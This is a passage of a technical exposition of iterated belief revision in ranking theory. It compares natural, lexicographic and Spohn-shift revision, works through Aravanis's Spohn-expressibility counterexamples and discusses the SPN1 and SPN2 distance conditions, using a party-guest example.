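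Choosing the least penalties does not meet this condition. When the agent learns that Ann is coming, the penalty must be a whole number greater than 2 for κ and greater than 4 for 2κ, so the least penalties are 3 and 5. *Neither* then ends up as plausible as *both* if the agent started from κ, but more plausible than *both* if the agent started from 2κ. This happens because the least penalty always gives a previously disbelieved proposition a firmness of exactly 1, whatever the unit. Delgrande and Jin's parallel revision also gives a firmness of 1 when the agent learns a single, previously disbelieved proposition. Kern-Isberner and colleagues show that it does not preserve equivalence either, using an example with the same ranks as κ and 2κ.

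Scaling the penalties makes the choice of unit irrelevant, but it does not justify spacing the layers evenly. Suppose the layers of the party ordering are k apart, and the agent learns with firmness n that Ann is coming. *Only Ann* moves to 0, *both* to k, *neither* to n and *only Bob* to n + k, so *both* always stays ahead of *only Bob*. By varying k and n we can produce three of the five orderings that the DP postulates allow, but not the two in which *both* is level with *only Bob* or behind it. Those require uneven gaps, as in λ. Evenly spaced ranks make the two arrivals independent, so they are not a neutral way to represent this ordering.

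Hahn (2025), in *Equivalence and Splitting Techniques for Ranking Functions in Knowledge Representation*, describes the 2024 results as first steps. Hahn lists three open questions: which ranking function is most suitable for revising an ordering, when the choice does not matter, and whether empty layers are an advantage or a drawback.

### Rank versions of ordering-only rules

The choice of ranks also makes no difference if the rule ignores the distances between them. Kern-Isberner and colleagues describe two ways to turn a rule for orderings into a rule for ranking functions that ignores these distances.

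One way is to translate the ranks into an ordering, revise the ordering, and number the new layers without gaps. Any two ranking functions with the same ordering then become identical after one report. The agent can lose information even when the report adds nothing new. Suppose the λ-agent hears that Ann is not coming, which it already believes. Natural revision leaves its ordering unchanged, but the renumbering turns λ into κ, so the agent no longer expects the guests to avoid each other.

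The other way is to define the rule directly on ranks so that it always produces the right ordering. Kern-Isberner and colleagues do this for natural and lexicographic revision:

- In the natural version, the most plausible A-worlds get rank 0, and every other world's rank rises by 1.
- In the lexicographic version, all ranks first drop by κ(A). The worlds outside A then rise by 1 plus the highest rank that any A-world had before the revision, which puts them all behind the A-worlds.

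The table shows the ranks after the party agents learn that Ann is coming.

| World | κ, natural | λ, natural | κ, lexicographic | λ, lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| only Bob | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| only Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The agents still have different ranks but the same ordering, and their orderings will stay the same as each other's no matter how many reports follow. The difference in λ remains after the revision but can never affect what the agents believe.

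Neither version preserves proportions when all the ranks are multiplied by a constant, because each adds 1 whatever the unit. For example, if we start from 2κ, the natural version puts *neither* at 1, as it does for κ, but puts *both* at 7.

The lexicographic version preserves the distances between A-worlds because it moves them as one block and the remaining worlds as another. It is therefore a case of Spohn's shift, with a firmness large enough to separate the blocks completely. The natural version can change the distances between A-worlds, which no shift can do. In κ, *both* was one rank behind *only Ann*, but after the revision it is four ranks behind. Natural revision can operate on ranks, but it does not use them as Spohn intended.

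### What it takes to reproduce a rule

This distinction matters when we start from a rule and look for ranks that fit it. If the rule may change the ranks in any way, the task is easy. Sauerwald and Beierle (2022), in *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally*, assume countably many states of belief and give a different ranking function to each group of states that behave alike. The method fails if an agent without opinions can be in several states, since only one ranking function represents the absence of opinions.

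Ranks used in this way can store almost anything. Sauerwald and Beierle prove that revision rules satisfying the AGM and DP postulates can carry out any computation possible on a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. Their construction needs only four worlds. The rank of one world records the machine's internal state, and the rank of another encodes everything on its tape. Each time the agent completes a step of the computation, the four worlds return to the same order, except that two of them tie when the machine halts, so the computation takes place entirely in the gaps between their ranks.

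In 2025, Aravanis asked a stricter question, in which ranks may change only by Spohn's shift. A ranking function imitates a rule at a given state if, for every finite series of reports, some choice of positive firmnesses makes the shifts produce the same final beliefs as the rule. A rule is Spohn-expressible if, at every state, some ranking function imitates it. The firmnesses may differ from one report to the next, because a rule for orderings does not specify them.

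Aravanis restricts the analysis to reports that contradict the agent's current beliefs. For such reports, every Spohn-expressible rule satisfies the DP postulates and Independence. Natural revision violates Independence, so it is not Spohn-expressible. Lexicographic revision is Spohn-expressible, because the agent can always choose a firmness high enough to put all the A-worlds first.

Spohn-expressible rules also share the known problems of the DP postulates. Aravanis mentions that the postulates conflict with Rohit Parikh's principle of relevance, which requires that news about one subject not change beliefs about an unrelated subject. An agent that drops the news about Bob when it hears that Ann has cancelled violates this principle.

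### A rule that no ranks can match

Aravanis proved that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, with or without Independence, do not describe exactly the Spohn-expressible rules, although Darwiche and Pearl modelled them on Spohn's shift. The counterexample uses five worlds, w₁ to w₅. Three basic statements give eight worlds, and the remaining three stay tied in last place throughout. The table shows how the agent, in its initial state, would respond to either of two reports.

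| Report | Ordering (= marks a tie) |
|---|---|
| (start) | w₁, w₂ = w₃, w₄, w₅ |
| The actual world is neither w₁ nor w₂ | w₃, w₄, w₁, w₂, w₅ |
| The actual world is neither w₁ nor w₃ | w₂, w₁, w₄, w₅, w₃ |

Both responses satisfy the DP postulates. Under the report that excludes w₁ and w₂, for instance, w₃, w₄ and w₅ keep their order, and w₁ stays ahead of w₂. Independence also holds, because w₂ and w₃ were tied and in each case the one compatible with the report moves ahead.

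Now suppose that some ranking function κ imitates the rule at this state.

1. κ must order the worlds as the agent does, or it would give the wrong beliefs after some single report. So κ(w₁) = 0 and κ(w₂) = κ(w₃).
2. When the agent accepts the report that excludes w₁ and w₂, those two worlds rise together, while w₄ and w₅ drop together. The distance from w₁ to w₂ is still κ(w₂), and the distance from w₄ to w₅ is still κ(w₅) − κ(w₄). In the new ordering, w₁ and w₂ both lie strictly between w₄ and w₅, so κ(w₂) < κ(w₅) − κ(w₄).
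3. When the agent instead accepts the report that excludes w₁ and w₃, it is w₄ and w₅ that lie strictly between w₁ and w₃. So κ(w₅) − κ(w₄) < κ(w₃).
4. Together these give κ(w₂) < κ(w₅) − κ(w₄) < κ(w₃) = κ(w₂), which is impossible.

The firmness of the reports does not matter, because it moves both worlds in a pair by the same amount. The rule fails because it stretches or shrinks distances differently for different reports. The DP postulates allow this, since they only require two worlds to keep their order when the report is true in both or false in both.

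### Choosing a firmness with hindsight

This proof assumes more than the definition of imitation requires. Steps 2 and 3 assume that the agent accepts each report with a fixed firmness that must give the right result whatever it hears next. But the definition requires only that suitable firmnesses exist for each complete series of reports so, read literally, it allows the firmness of the first report to depend on the second.

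For example, suppose w₁ to w₅ have ranks 0, 2, 2, 4 and 8. After the report that excludes w₁ and w₃, w₄ has rank 2 and w₅ has rank 6. If n is the firmness, w₁ has rank n and w₃ has rank n + 2. Putting w₁ ahead of w₄ requires n to be 1, and putting w₅ ahead of w₃ requires n to be at least 5, so no single firmness does both. However, if the next report is "w₁ or w₄", a firmness of 1 gives the right belief, and if it is "w₃ or w₅", a firmness of 5 does. When the firmness is chosen to suit the next report, these ranks match the rule for every series of two reports that begins with either report in the table.

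An agent has to decide how firmly to accept today's report before it hears tomorrow's, so the stricter reading in the proof is the sensible one. But the theorem does not depend on it, because a variant of the party example refutes the literal version too. Consider an agent with the usual ordering *neither, only Bob, only Ann, both*. How it continues depends on the first report it receives:

- If the report is that Bob is coming, or that he is not, the agent continues as if the four worlds had ranks 0, 3, 4 and 5.
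- After any other first report, it continues as if they had the ranks in λ, which are 0, 1, 2 and 6.

In both cases the agent uses Darwiche and Pearl's rank-based rule, which adds 1 to the rank of every world that the report excludes, so every revision satisfies the DP postulates and Independence.

If this agent hears that Ann is coming and then that Bob is, it believes only Bob is coming. If instead it hears that Bob is coming, then that Ann is, and finally that Bob has cancelled, it believes neither is coming. Suppose a ranking function matches both results, with *only Bob* at rank x, *only Ann* at y and *both* at z.

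In the series that begins with Ann, suppose the agent accepts the report about her with firmness m. *Only Bob* then has rank x + m and *both* has rank z − y. For the agent to conclude that only Bob is coming, x + m must be less than z − y, so z must be greater than x + y.

In the series that begins with Bob, let m and n be the firmnesses of the reports about Bob and Ann. After the report about Bob, *both* has rank z − x, *neither* has rank m and *only Ann* has rank y + m. When the agent accepts the report about Ann, *neither* rises to m + n, and *only Ann* drops by the smaller of z − x and y + m. For *neither* to remain more plausible than *only Ann*, that drop must be less than y. Since y + m is at least y, the drop must be z − x, so z is less than x + y.

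No ranks satisfy both requirements, whatever firmnesses we choose for each series. If the agent hears about Ann first, it behaves as if her arrival were a reason against Bob's, but if it hears about Bob first, it behaves as if the two arrivals supported each other. The DP postulates and Independence allow this because they apply to one revision at a time and don't constrain how the agent's responses to different reports relate to each other.

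### Two conditions on distances

Aravanis proposed two further conditions to exclude rules like the one with five worlds. The conditions compare distances using changes in the ordering instead of numbers, much as Hild and Spohn did with contractions.

Take two pairs of worlds and a series of reports, none of which is true in one member of a pair and false in the other. Under Spohn's shift, the distance within each pair then stays the same throughout. If the worlds of one pair end up tied with those of the other, one to one, the two distances must be equal. If both worlds of one pair end up between the worlds of the other, the distance in the inner pair cannot be greater. We can also link such comparisons into chains. The conditions require the results to be consistent:

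- **SPN1.** If two distances come out equal, neither ever comes out shorter than the other.
- **SPN2.** If one distance comes out shorter than another, the second never comes out shorter than the first.

The rule with five worlds violates both. At the start, w₂ and w₃ are tied, so the distance from w₁ to w₂ equals the distance from w₁ to w₃. But the distance from w₄ to w₅ comes out longer than the distance from w₁ to w₂ and shorter than the distance from w₁ to w₃.

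Every Spohn-expressible rule satisfies the two conditions, since real distances between ranks cannot conflict in these ways. SPN2 and C2 together imply Independence, so Independence becomes redundant. Aravanis left open whether SPN1 and SPN2, together with C1 and C2, are sufficient as well as necessary for a rule to be Spohn-expressible.

The agent whose ranks depend on the first report suggests that SPN1 and SPN2 are not sufficient. If it hears that Ann is coming, its ordering becomes *only Ann, neither, only Bob, both*, so the step from *neither* to *only Bob* is shorter than the step from *only Ann* to *both*. If it hears that Bob is coming and then that he is not, its ordering becomes *neither, only Bob, both, only Ann*, so the step from *only Bob* to *both* is shorter than the step from *neither* to *only Ann*. These comparisons involve different pairs of distances. Neither is ever reversed,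 and combining them with the other comparisons produces no contradiction, so the initial state satisfies SPN1 and SPN2. The agent has ordinary ranks from the first report onwards, so its later states satisfy both conditions too.

Yet no ranking function allows both comparisons, because the first requires z to be greater than x + y and the second requires it to be less. Reasons are mutual in ranking theory, so if Ann's arrival is a reason against Bob's, then Bob's arrival is a reason against Ann's. The conditions leave this out. SPN1 and SPN2 compare one distance with another but do not connect these two comparisons, so a complete set of conditions would need a principle that does.

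*Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* (1991) already named finding such a set as a goal for future research. It called for axioms that a revision rule satisfies if and only if the rule coincides with one of Spohn's.
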